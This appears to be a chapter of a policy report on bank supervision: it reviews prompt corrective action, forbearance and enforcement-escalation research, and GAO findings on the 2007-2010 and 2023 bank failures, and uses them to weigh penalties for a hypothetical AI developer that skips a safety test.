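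Kasa and Spiegel (2003), in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, propose judging each bank against the others. In their model, a bank's results depend on its effort, on luck that affects every bank, and on luck that affects it alone. The regulator sees only the results. It can close banks whose ratio of assets to liabilities falls below a fixed level, or those whose ratio falls far enough below the industry average. For the same level of effort by banks, the second rule costs taxpayers less because the regulator doesn't punish banks for a recession. Data on more than 12,000 American banks from 1992 to 1997 suggest that supervisors already did something similar, since both a bank's own ratio and the industry average helped predict closure.

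That approach would be risky for a safety duty. If every developer skipped the test, none would fall below the average. Kasa and Spiegel acknowledge that banks could in principle collude to lower the standard, but think banking is too competitive for this to matter much. A handful of AI developers could collude more easily, and competition could lower the standard even without collusion.

Sometimes forbearance is the better policy. *Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (Kocherlakota and Shim 2005, published in a journal in 2007) models entrepreneurs who borrow from banks against collateral such as land. An entrepreneur can walk away with the project and lose only the collateral. If land prices collapse, the project is as productive as before, but the bank can no longer make the entrepreneur repay. Closing the bank recovers some money by ending a useful project early.

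Suppose depositors put 100 into a project that will be worth 150 if it finishes. The bank can collect up to 150 if the collateral keeps its value and nothing if the price collapses. With a 20 percent chance of collapse, it can collect up to 120 on average, more than the 100 deposited. Taxpayers can then charge enough for deposit insurance in good times to cover the losses in bad times, so the regulator should let the project finish. With a 40 percent chance of collapse, the average falls to 90. Premiums can no longer cover the losses, so the regulator must end some projects early, assuming this recovers most of the money. If a collapse is likely enough, the regulator should act as soon as it happens.

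So the best response to a collapse depends partly on how likely it was beforehand. But Kocherlakota and Shim model the collapse as bad luck and leave out moral hazard. Their argument could justify patience with a developer whose model had a flaw that no available test would have found. It does little to justify patience with Larkfield, which chose to skip the test. Acharya, Lenzu and Wang (2023), in *Zombie Lending and Policy Traps*, find that even when a large shock calls for some forbearance, too much of it leads weak banks to keep lending to unproductive firms. These firms hurt healthier competitors, and policymakers who keep trying to avoid a short recession can become trapped in forbearance.

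Shim (2011), in *Dynamic Prudential Regulation*, asks whether prompt corrective action is the best design when bankers can misbehave. The banker secretly chooses how much risk to take, is the only one who sees the returns, and may abandon the bank. Closing the bank wastes value. In the best arrangement, the bank pays an insurance premium based on its risk, and the regulator closes a bank that is short of capital at random, with a set probability, whereas prompt corrective action always requires closure. A 2006 version of Shim's paper shows that the regulator could also close part of the bank instead of using a lottery. Vo (2009), in *Optimality of prompt corrective action in a continuous-time model with recapitalization possibility*, also concludes that the premium should depend on the bank's capital.

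A lottery makes sense here because closure is wasteful, so the regulator wants only as much of it as will keep the banker careful. For Larkfield, an 8 percent chance of exclusion would have an expected cost of 8, enough to deter a breach worth 7. But the government would have to exclude Larkfield whenever the company lost the draw, and Shim's model does not cover a regulator that would rather back down. Taking away 8 percent of Larkfield's business every time would cost the company about as much on average, and officials would find that easier to carry out. Shim's result therefore supports penalties that match the gain from a breach, even if officials could be trusted to use exclusion.

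### The enforcement pyramid

Most of these models concern a single decision to close a bank or leave it open. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a series of escalating steps in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the bottom, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, loss of the licence. A regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm does not cooperate and comes back down when it does. The pyramid narrows towards the top because the regulator should need each harsher step less often.

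Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic is in a weak position, because it can rarely justify using it. They also insisted on keeping a severe sanction as a last resort. A warning letter does a firm little harm by itself, so it works mainly because the firm fears what may follow. Their argument supports adding milder steps before exclusion, but not abandoning exclusion.

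In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had successfully managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. These communities typically used graduated sanctions, with a light penalty at first and heavier ones for serious or repeated offences. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone taking too much from the common land might demand only some cash or sake, while the village could ostracise or even banish the worst offenders.

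The light penalties often cost less than an offender could gain, so Becker's calculation does not explain why they worked. Ostrom argued that people were willing to follow the rules as long as they believed most others did too. A small fine reminded the offender that somebody was watching and reassured everyone else that cheating was noticed. A public surcharge could similarly show Larkfield's rivals that they were not the only ones paying for tests. But Ostrom's villagers could watch one another at work and expected to remain neighbours for life. An AI developer usually cannot see whether a competitor ran a test, and it may believe the competition will be over in a few years.

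### If nobody believes in the last step

A sequence of penalties can deter no more than the sum of the penalties that firms believe they will face. Suppose Larkfield's managers expect a breach to lose them 9 through a surcharge, 4 through a higher retention and 12 through a deployment restriction. Together these penalties deter any breach worth less than 25. If releasing a model before a rival is worth 40, Larkfield will skip the test and accept the penalties. If the managers see a 5 percent chance of exclusion, the total rises only to 30, and if they think the government would never use exclusion, it stays at 25.

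In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a way to get more compliance from limited penalties. The regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group, which it inspects more often and fines more heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules moves into the strict group and can leave only by complying. It then has two reasons to comply, since doing so avoids the fine and may return it to the lenient group.

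Harrington wanted to explain why American firms often obeyed pollution rules even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued violators and the expected penalties were small. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest instead that the agency tolerates some breaches in return for better compliance elsewhere. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result depends heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's scheme in a laboratory and found that participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted.

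Evidence from actual regulation is more encouraging. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied American air pollution rules, under which repeat offenders face higher fines and may become "high priority violators". They estimated that without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher for the same amount of fines, and fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep damage at its actual level. These figures come from a model of how plants and the regulator behave, not from observing what happened when escalation was removed. They suggest that a regulator can get much more compliance from the same fines by concentrating them on repeat offenders.

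Escalation raises the limit on deterrence but does not remove it, so a government would still want firms to believe it would use the last step. It could make exclusion more believable by reducing the harm to everyone except the developer. Bank supervisors can close a small bank over a weekend partly because its depositors keep their insurance. If exclusion took away Larkfield's right to sell new products but kept the protection for victims of its existing ones, the public damage might fall from 30 to 10. The official would then want to exclude Larkfield, because the warning to other developers is worth 12.

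The government could also reserve the last step for the worst offender. *Let the Worst One Fail* models a government that cannot stop itself from rescuing the banking system as a whole. Such a government can still discipline individual banks by supporting the best performers and winding up the worst, for example through a merger. Banks then compete to avoid last place. The method still works if banks are only partial substitutes for one another. This matters for AI because customers have few other leading developers to turn to.

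### Penalties as a price

A firm may also come to see a small penalty as the price of breaking the rule. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Large companies are more calculating than parents, but Larkfield's engineers might feel a similar obligation to test their models, and a surcharge could weaken it.

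If a surcharge equalled the expected harm from a breach, Larkfield could treat it as a price without doing damage, because it would skip the test only when its gain exceeded that harm. But nobody can calculate the expected harm from an untested AI model with much confidence, and a surcharge that officials will readily impose is likely to be too low.

Raising the penalty every quarter can help end a continuing breach. Suppose an untested model earns Larkfield an extra 12 a quarter, and the surcharge starts at 10 and doubles every quarter. With a 90 percent chance of being imposed, the expected surcharge is 9 in the first quarter and 18 in the second. Larkfield expects to gain 3 in the first quarter but would expect to lose 6 in the second, so it runs the test after three months. Escalation shortens the breach but doesn't prevent it, so if most of the gain or the danger comes in the first few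 weeks after release, the opening penalty has to be large enough to deter the breach by itself.

Penalties on individuals are harder for a company to treat as a business expense. Joseph Harrington's *Comment on Antitrust Sanctions* (2010) discusses a proposal by Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright for punishing companies that fix prices. They argue that fines on companies cannot be raised enough to deter collusion, and they want more penalties on the people responsible, especially bans from corporate office. Prompt corrective action already works partly in this way through its pay limits and dismissals, so managers who would willingly spend shareholders' money on a fine also have their own pay and jobs at risk.

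### Suspending a mandatory rule

The legislature that passes a mandatory rule can suspend or repeal it, and the officials it binds may find ways around it. Japan introduced its own version of prompt corrective action in April 1998, during a long banking crisis, but Kocherlakota and Shim note that its regulators remained reluctant to close weak banks. The Niskanen Center's *Bailouts forever* argues that markets believe neither the United States' 2010 promise to end bank bailouts nor the European Union's similar promise in 2014.

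Still, a rule that a government can escape may be better than none. Kasa and Spiegel argue that legal constraints provide some commitment even when they contain generous exceptions, and that a regulator that expects to face the same problem again has reason to protect its reputation. An official can quietly decide not to act, but repealing a law takes public votes and time, during which a developer still has to pay the surcharge.

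Legislators probably have the strongest reason to intervene when a rule is about to shut down one or more firms that many voters depend on. A surcharge gives them less reason. But Congress weakened section 39 of the banking law in 1994 without a crisis, in response to banks' complaints about the burden. AI developers could lobby just as hard against a mild penalty, particularly if they expected to pay it often.

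## The bank failures of 2007 to 2010

Prompt corrective action had been law for about 15 years before supervisors had to use it on many banks at once. No insured bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. Then property prices collapsed, leaving banks with loans that borrowers could not repay, and failures rose from 3 in 2007 to 25 in 2008, 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010. The deposit insurance fund fell from $52 billion at the end of 2007 to a deficit of $21 billion two years later.

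Congress asked GAO how the regime had performed. GAO's report, *Bank Regulation* (2011), covers January 2006 to September 2010. GAO used regulatory data to follow every bank that fell into one of the three undercapitalized categories, and built statistical models to see which warning signs predicted failure. It also traced the histories of eight troubled banks and surveyed 44 supervisors, researchers and industry figures in two rounds, first collecting ideas for improving the regime and then asking the same people to rate those ideas. Twenty-nine completed the second round, and about half of them were supervisors judging rules that their own agencies applied.

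Three months later, the Offices of Inspector General at the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve published a joint review, *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011).

### What happened to the 569 banks

GAO counted 569 banks that entered prompt corrective action. The table shows where they stood in September 2010.

| Outcome | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
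| Merged or wound up, at little or no cost to the fund | 46 |
| Open, no longer undercapitalized and not on the problem list | 30 |

Only about 5 percent of the banks had clearly recovered. That figure slightly understates how well the regime worked, because 210 of the banks had entered it during the last 12 months of the study and had had little time to improve. The inspectors general, using slightly different dates and an easier test, found that 82 of 489 banks, or 17 percent, were off the problem list at the end of 2010, though this probably includes some that had merged with stronger banks.

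All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The losses ranged from 1 to 87 percent of a bank's assets, with a median of 27.7 percent. Supervisors are meant to close a bank while it still has some capital, so losses on this scale mean the assets were worth far less than the accounts showed.

Another 25 banks failed without entering the process. Their median loss was 29.1 percent of assets. They cost the fund an average of $443 million each, compared with $246 million for the other failures, mainly because they were larger. Regulators told GAO that banks that suddenly ran short of cash often failed before their capital had fallen far enough to trigger the first step. The largest of the 25, Washington Mutual, cost the fund nothing because JPMorgan Chase bought it.

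### Why capital falls late

A bank's capital falls only when the bank records a loss, which happens late in its decline. When borrowers miss payments, the bank has to estimate how much they will never repay and set that amount aside, which reduces its earnings. The bank records a loss once these charges exceed its other profits, and managers can delay this with optimistic estimates. Between 2008 and November 2010, about half of the FDIC-supervised banks with the worst examination rating had to make material corrections to their quarterly accounts, usually because examiners had found bad loans that the bank had not set money aside for.

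GAO compared the failed banks with healthy banks in the same states. In the table, bad loans include property the banks had repossessed.

| Quarter ending | Bad loans at banks that failed, % of assets | Bad loans at healthy banks, % of assets | Leverage ratio of banks that failed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| March 2007 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| December 2007 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
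| June 2008 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| December 2008 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| June 2009 | 11.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

At the end of 2007, the banks that would fail had three times as many bad loans as the healthy ones. Yet their leverage ratio was almost double the 5 percent required of a well capitalized bank.

In GAO's model, an average bank had a 2.8 percent chance of failing in the next year. If its bad loans were one standard deviation higher, the chance rose to 7.8 percent. Other warning signs were weak earnings, few securities that the bank could sell quickly, dependence on large certificates of deposit, and lending concentrated in a few sectors. Capital was also a good predictor, but mainly in the short term. When GAO extended the forecast from one year to two, the weight on capital fell by more than three-quarters, while the weight on bad loans rose by about half.

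The model also flagged the 25 banks that bypassed the process. Using data from early 2008, it estimated their average chance of failing within a year at 20 percent, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. GAO fitted the model to the same failures it was used to predict, so the model would have been less accurate if used at the time. But research on earlier crises had already identified every indicator except loan concentration.

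Once capital began to fall, it fell quickly. The inspectors general examined 108 failed banks that had entered the process and found that only 22 had passed through all three undercapitalized categories. Twenty had dropped straight from well or adequately capitalized to critically undercapitalized. Congress seems to have expected banks to move down one category at a time, as the invented Millbrook did.

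In a slightly larger group of 120 failures, the median bank became undercapitalized 107 days before it failed. That is about the time allowed for a bank to write a capital restoration plan and for its supervisor to review it.

An AI backstop would have the same weakness if its penalties depended on claims paid or damage done, because those figures also worsen only after the risky conduct. Larkfield's skipped test is more like careless lending, which happens before the losses appear. But bank supervisors found it hard to act against careless lending while the loans were still profitable.

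### What supervisors did with their discretion

Supervisors had usually identified a bank as troubled before it failed. GAO checked 252 failed banks against the agencies' internal watch lists and found that 82.5 percent had been on one in the two years before failing. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days.

Enforcement came much later. GAO reviewed 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009. Half had faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days, and 28 percent had faced none until their last 90. Supervisors acted sooner at banks that failed after June 2009, where the shares were 22 and 8 percent.

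GAO's eight case studies show how much supervisors' responses varied. Supervisors put one bank on a watch list at the end of 2006 and took their first action in July 2007, and the bank was still open in March 2011. They put another on a watch list at the end of 2007 but did nothing more forceful for 18 months, and it failed. Eight cases cannot show that earlier action kept banks open, and the only other survivor had been significantly undercapitalized for five months before its supervisor took any action outside section 38.

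Examiners often said that a bank's apparently strong earnings and capital had limited what they could do about its risks. Their ratings also gave more weight to a bank's current finances than to how well it controlled its risks. Supervisors had struggled with the same problem in the 1980s, and they largely failed to use the powers that Congress created in response. The inspectors general found that the OCC had used section 39 to demand plans from 21 banks, but the other agencies rarely used it, and supervisors hardly ever moved a bank down a category for unsafe practices. Most banks that entered prompt corrective action were under another kind of formal order, which supervisors had typically issued after the bank's finances began to deteriorate.

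Premiums did not restrain the riskiest banks either. The ten costliest failures cost the fund $36.1 billion, and those banks had paid $243.5 million in premiums, or 0.67 percent of the loss. Any insurer pays customers who file large claims more than it collected from them, so the gap alone does not prove the premiums were too low. But the inspectors general had already concluded, in separate reviews of two large failures, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, that the premiums did not cover the risk.

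Supervisors closed 105 of the 117 critically undercapitalized banks within the required 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. They hesitated over steps milder than closure, the most severe one, which complicates the argument that officials will use mild penalties more readily than severe ones. They were probably readier to close banks because the law required it and insured depositors did not suffer from it.

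Most of the banks that supervisors closed were small. The median bank that failed after entering prompt corrective action had $263 million in assets. GAO left 13 institutions out of its analysis because they received special government assistance and stayed open. Some officials told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely to get help or extra time. The leading AI developers would resemble those large banks more than the ones that supervisors closed.

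### What the comparison of losses cannot show

The restrictions may have saved the fund more than the similar median losses of 27.7 and 29.1 percent suggest. A bank enters prompt corrective action because it has already lost most of its capital, whereas the 25 banks that bypassed it may have had more left. If the restrictions had no effect, the banks that went through them might have been expected to cost the fund more than those 25.

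GAO tried to correct for such differences by comparing banks with similar levels of bad loans, securities and deposits. In that comparison, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at the banks that had gone through the process. For a bank of average size, with $956 million in assets, the saving would be between $10 million and $29 million. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 25 banks in one group, a real saving of that size would be hard to detect.

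The comparison also leaves out every bank that did not fail. If the restrictions pushed some of the 46 merged or dissolved banks into a cheap exit, or helped some of the 30 recoveries, that benefit would not appear in the losses of failed banks. The comparison also cannot show whether the threat of restrictions made bankers more careful while their banks were still healthy, because all 295 failed banks had operated under the same law for years and any such effect would have reached both groups. A better test would need similar banks outside the regime, but every insured American bank was subject to it.

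The Federal Reserve argued that banks failed to recover because investors had no money for them, not because the restrictions were ineffective. GAO replied that a crisis is when the regime has to work. Both points are fair, but the first matters for AI. An undercapitalized bank needs outside money to comply, and in 2009 it often couldn't find any, whereas Larkfield could run its missing test without finding an investor.

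### Evidence that the rules helped

The best evidence of a benefit comes from the years just after Congress passed the law. *Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 1998) studied 2,552 commercial banks with at least $100 million in assets. The steps took effect only in December 1992, so the study compares 1992 and 1993 with a 1991 baseline.

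The number of insured commercial banks in the three undercapitalized categories fell from 388 at the end of 1991 to 142 a year later and 48 at the end of 1993. Some of those banks presumably failed or merged instead of recovering. But the statistical model, which follows individual banks, shows that undercapitalized banks rebuilt their capital ratios faster in 1992 than in 1991, and by one measure almost twice as fast. Adequately capitalized banks, which faced few restrictions, also raised their ratios faster, apparently to gain a margin above the threshold. FDIC officials described the same behavior to GAO almost two decades later.

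The weaker banks in the study moved towards assets with lower risk weights in 1992 and 1993, whereas some economists had feared that banks forced to hold more capital would compensate by choosing riskier assets. The results for bad loans were mixed.

Prompt corrective action was only one cause of these changes. Aggarwal and Jacques found that higher bank profits also raised capital. The international capital rules agreed in Basel in 1988 were affecting banks in the same period. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behavior* uses the same type of model to study those rules in six countries, including the United States, from 1988 to 1995. It is hard to tell how much of the American improvement came from prompt corrective action, how much from profits and how much from the Basel rules.

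Of 28 people who answered GAO's survey, 27 agreed that prompt corrective action gives banks a reason to avoid or fix a shortage of capital. Only 16 thought it made banks less likely to fail, and 16 thought it reduced forbearance.

Regulators also valued the regime for making closures orderly. The 90-day deadline gave the FDIC and potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which FDIC officials believed led to higher bids. State regulators, who often faced strong pressure to wait, could point to a clear rule. GAO reported these opinions without measuring the effect, but one figure from the inspectors general does support them. One quarter before failure, the median bank had equity of 1.76 percent of its assets, compared with minus 1.03 percent for failures between 1980 and 1994. Supervisors were therefore closing banks earlier than before, but the gain was small compared with losses of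 more than a quarter of assets.

### The cost of waiting

Early FDIC estimates suggested that failures cost more under prompt corrective action than before it. Losses averaged 25.0 percent of assets for failures between 2006 and 2010, up from 20.6 percent between 1980 and 1994. The rate hardly changed for thrifts but more than doubled for commercial banks, from 11.4 to 25.1 percent. The FDIC warned that its estimates could change over the next five to ten years. The later crisis was also much more sudden, so the comparison does not show that the law made losses worse. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, still takes the higher loss rate as a sign that the regime needs a different trigger.

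Overvalued assets explain much of the damage. At 190 failed banks, the FDIC's advisers estimated the assets' market value at a median of 36 percent below book value, partly because the depressed market had few buyers. At that discount, Millbrook's failure would leave a shortfall of about $320 million instead of $29 million. Closing Millbrook three months earlier at the same discount would save only $11 million, so a slightly higher capital threshold helps little when the accounts are that wrong.

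Closing banks much earlier might have saved more. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimate that delay in closing 433 commercial banks that failed between 2007 and 2014 may have cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the FDIC's estimated closure costs. By their measures, which count likely losses on bad loans sooner than the official ratios do, the banks reached the 2 percent threshold an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed. The estimate covers only banks that failed, so it omits the cost of closing banks that the same rule would have caught but that later recovered.

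Cole and White's result and the finding that supervisors closed banks on time can both be true, because the 90 days begin only when a bank's accounts show that its capital has nearly gone. Congress took away most of the discretion over closure, but bankers and examiners still had to decide how much a doubtful loan was worth. Automatic penalties for AI developers could similarly shift the argument from whether to punish Larkfield to whether its test was good enough.

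Acting on earlier signs would also restrict many banks that were going to survive. Between January 2006 and March 2010, 679 banks went on the FDIC's problem list but never became undercapitalized, and only 25 of them had failed by the end of 2010. If the list had been the trigger, the law would have restricted all 679. But 96 percent of a sample of these banks were under formal enforcement orders, which may be one reason so few failed. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Verner 2026) lists critics who blame supervisors for delay and others who blame them for restricting credit too much.

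GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers tied to unsafe practices, as it had in 1991. Of the 29 people it surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the regime. Twenty-eight gave a view on a trigger based on asset quality, and 26 of them thought it would help. The FDIC worried about unintended consequences. Regulators had tried in the 1990s to build loan concentration into the capital rules, but could not find a reliable measure. In 2013 they raised some of the capital thresholds. GAO noted that by June 2015 they were still considering the other triggers and had not adopted any.

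## Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in 2023

California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on March 10, 2023, and New York's regulator closed Signature Bank two days later. Each was larger than any bank that failed between 2007 and 2010 except Washington Mutual. Regulators did not use prompt corrective action because neither bank had reported a shortage of capital. Yet examiners had been criticizing both banks since 2018 for the kinds of weakness that caused them to fail.

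### Strong capital, unstable deposits

At the end of 2022, SVB had about $209 billion in assets and Signature had about $110 billion. Common equity tier 1 capital was 12 percent of risk-weighted assets at SVB's parent company and 10 percent at Signature. A bank needs 6.5 percent to count as well capitalized. GAO noted in a March 2024 report that the parent's ratio was above average for companies of similar size, and that the FDIC's inspector general found that Signature was well capitalized before it failed.

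Other figures looked much worse. From 2019 to 2021, SVB's assets grew by 198 percent and Signature's by 134 percent, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. Both banks also relied heavily on deposits above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit. Depositors with more than the limit have good reason to leave a weak bank, and their withdrawals can drain it long before its capital falls to a threshold.

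SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022. A bond that costs $100 and pays 1.5 percent a year for ten years is worth about $76 if new bonds pay 4.5 percent. A bank that keeps the bond to the end still gets its $100 back, so the capital rules let SVB leave such losses out of its ratios. But a bank that needs the cash sooner to repay depositors has to sell at about $76.

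Suppose Millbrook, the invented bank with $1 billion in assets and $80 million in capital, held $400 million of these bonds. Its unrecorded loss would be about $95 million, more than its capital. Its leverage ratio would still be 8 percent, and section 38 would let it grow and pay dividends.

Signature was in trouble partly because the digital assets industry withdrew deposits as interest rates rose and that market became more volatile. In March 2023, uninsured depositors rushed to withdraw from both banks. Capital had been a late indicator of bad loans in the earlier crisis, but this time it did not indicate the banks' problems at all.

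At the end of that month the FDIC expected the failures to cost its fund $22.5 billion, including $20 billion for SVB. By November 2024, GAO put the estimated net loss at $3.2 billion. Most of the difference is probably due to a special charge on other banks, which the FDIC was using to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. The government protected those depositors even though nobody had promised them this, which supports the suspicion that a government would also pay the victims of an AI developer it had excluded.

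### Five years of findings

The Federal Reserve was SVB's main federal supervisor, and the FDIC was Signature's. When a Federal Reserve examiner finds a fault, the examiner usually issues a written "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the fault is urgent. The FDIC issues supervisory recommendations and refers the most serious ones to the bank's board. The table uses GAO's counts. Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it.

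| Year | All findings issued to SVB | SVB findings on liquidity or risk management | Liquidity recommendations issued to Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 14 | 3 | 18 |
| 2020 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| 2022 | 15 | 4 | not available |
| 2023, to March | 1 | 0 | not available |

Signature still had unresolved problems despite its zeros. In 2018 the FDIC told the bank to improve its liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals, and its plan for raising cash in an emergency. Several of those recommendations were still open when the bank failed. In 2019 the FDIC lowered Signature's liquidity rating from 2 to 3, on a scale where 5 is worst, and made another 12 recommendations about its exposure to market movements. In 2021 it made 12 more about the bank's models.

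In 2020, examiners noted that SVB's stress tests showed plenty of liquidity but did not show how the bank would fare in crises lasting 30 days or less. The next year they found "foundational shortcomings" in the tests, the bank's liquidity limits and its emergency funding plans. Some key assumptions came from banks that were not comparable to SVB. The Federal Reserve's own review after the failure found that SVB had failed its internal tests and had no workable plan for raising cash under stress.

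These warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight. Of the 68 findings issued to SVB, 53 concerned something other than liquidity or risk management, and GAO does not say how many banks with similar records survived. But Federal Reserve officials told GAO that SVB had three times as many findings as the average bank in its supervisory group.

### Why the findings did not become orders

A finding is supposed to start a sequence of increasingly strong actions. If the bank does not fix the fault, or the fault is serious enough, the supervisor can take informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank commits to fixing it. The supervisor can then move to formal measures, including written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines. The sequence resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but no rule required examiners to escalate.

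The Federal Reserve began an informal action against SVB in July 2022 and had not finalized it when the bank failed eight months later. The FDIC issued an enforcement action against Signature on March 11, 2023, the day before the bank closed.

One of several likely causes of the delay was that both agencies based enforcement mainly on a bank's overall rating, and typically acted when it reached 3 or worse. The rating covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Because it is not an average of those parts, a 3 for liquidity alone did not have to lead to an order against Signature.

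Federal Reserve examiners were also supposed to weigh ten other factors, including how many findings were open and how much they mattered to the bank's safety. But the procedures did not specify how many findings were too many, or which ones mattered. SVB's examiners generally told GAO that the procedures were clear, though they had not acted on them in time. One examiner wanted to know when to consider escalating if a bank had only partly fixed a problem. The FDIC had 11 such factors, but its officials said they used them only to choose between formal and informal action, not to decide whether to act.

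GAO's November 2024 review, based partly on interviews with 109 examiners at the three federal agencies, found further weaknesses at the FDIC. Examiners at two banks were concerned that managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them or had not been open to other views. The FDIC had no central system for tracking its recommendations and did not require managers responsible for large banks to rotate to other banks after a few years. GAO recommended rotation to prevent close relationships with bank executives, but the FDIC disagreed.

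Neither agency made much use of section 39, the part of the banking law meant for faults that have not yet reduced capital. The Federal Reserve had never used it to escalate a concern, and the FDIC had done so three times since January 2018.

GAO concludes that vague procedures could have contributed to the delay at SVB, and that faster escalation could have helped to prevent the failures. An order in 2021 would have given SVB time to change its investments before interest rates rose, but the bank had been slow to fix earlier faults and might have been slow to obey. Supervisors had evidence of the problem and legal powers to deal with it, but they were not obliged to move to the next step by a certain date.

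### Fixed triggers or examiners' judgment

After the 2023 failures, GAO again asked Congress to consider adding triggers other than capital to prompt corrective action, giving interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management as examples. GAO also wanted the Federal Reserve to put measurable criteria into its escalation procedures, a change that would not need a new law.

The Federal Reserve accepted the recommendation about its procedures, but its officials told GAO that examiners need discretion to fit their response to each bank, and that more specific criteria could leave them little room to interpret an emerging risk. FDIC officials thought non-capital triggers would cost little to implement and would help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023. But they warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one, and that the public might see some triggers as restrictions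 on lending.

The FDIC's warning about past crises has some merit. The asset-quality trigger favoured in GAO's survey after the previous crisis would probably have missed SVB, because the bank's main problem was a fall in the price of its securities, not borrowers who could not repay. A trigger based on rapid growth would have caught both banks, but it might also have restricted banks that were growing safely.

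The supervisors' case is weaker as a defence of what happened. Examiners at both banks had the discretion to respond to an unfamiliar combination of risks and recognized important parts of it, but they chose to wait. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, takes a middle position in a report that GAO cites. Fixed rules can overlook the risks of an unusual business, but they guarantee a minimum response that supervisors can add to using their judgment.

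A trigger based on how long a fault goes uncorrected can apply to any fault, so regulators don't have to predict the next crisis. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider enforcement whenever a bank had repeated or failed to correct a serious finding by the end of an examination cycle, usually 12 to 18 months. An examiner who thinks enforcement is unnecessary must explain why in writing to regional managers.

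Such a deadline would have forced Signature's examiners to consider enforcement as early as 2019, though they could still have decided against it. FDIC officials told GAO that they intended to make escalation the expected result. A similar deadline would suit an AI backstop, because nobody can yet list every dangerous fault in an AI developer's safety work. But examiners who want to avoid a confrontation could write fewer serious findings or declare them fixed too soon.

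Congress had already ordered something close to GAO's triggers after the 2008 financial crisis. Section 166 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires the Federal Reserve to set early-remediation rules for large bank holding companies, based on capital and on forward-looking measures, which could include liquidity and weaknesses in risk management. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 and never finalized it. Its officials told GAO that other rules achieve much of what Congress wanted, but acknowledged that substantive parts of the requirement have not been implemented.

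A finished rule might still have missed SVB, because in 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatically applying Dodd-Frank's stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve can still extend those standards to companies above $100 billion.

Congress had not acted on GAO's proposal by February 2026, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. In August 2026, more than three years after SVB failed, Federal Reserve staff were still evaluating their escalation procedures, but they had trained examiners to write better findings.

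### The August 2026 rule

That same month, the OCC and FDIC decided to limit what their examiners may formally criticize. Their final rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), defines "unsafe or unsound practice," a phrase Congress had left undefined. Such a practice can justify a cease-and-desist order, a fine or the termination of deposit insurance.

Under the rule, an unsafe or unsound practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence. It must also have already materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Possible harm is not enough, but the agencies declined to attach a percentage to "likely" or an amount to "material" because they thought numbers would give a false sense of precision. Smaller harms count as material at riskier banks.

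The rule sets a lower standard for a matter requiring attention. Examiners may issue one if they could reasonably expect an imprudent practice to cause material harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has broken a banking law. They may raise lesser concerns only as "supervisory observations", which a bank is free to ignore. Examiners may not require a plan to address an observation, or upgrade it to a formal finding merely because the bank has ignored it through several examinations.

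The agencies also state that failing to fix a formal finding is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. The bank must still correct the fault, but an agency can issue an order for unsafe practice only if it shows that the fault itself meets the stricter test, however long it has gone uncorrected. This weakens the idea behind the FDIC's 2023 instruction, which treated delay as a reason to consider enforcement.

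Signature's poor emergency funding plan might still qualify, because the agencies cite inadequate funding arrangements as an example of a practice that can endanger the insurance fund without first harming the bank's finances.

The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin to banks, explains that examiners and bankers should put material financial risks ahead of policies, process and documentation. The OCC expects fewer findings and enforcement actions, and estimates that this will probably save the banks it supervises more than $100 million a year.

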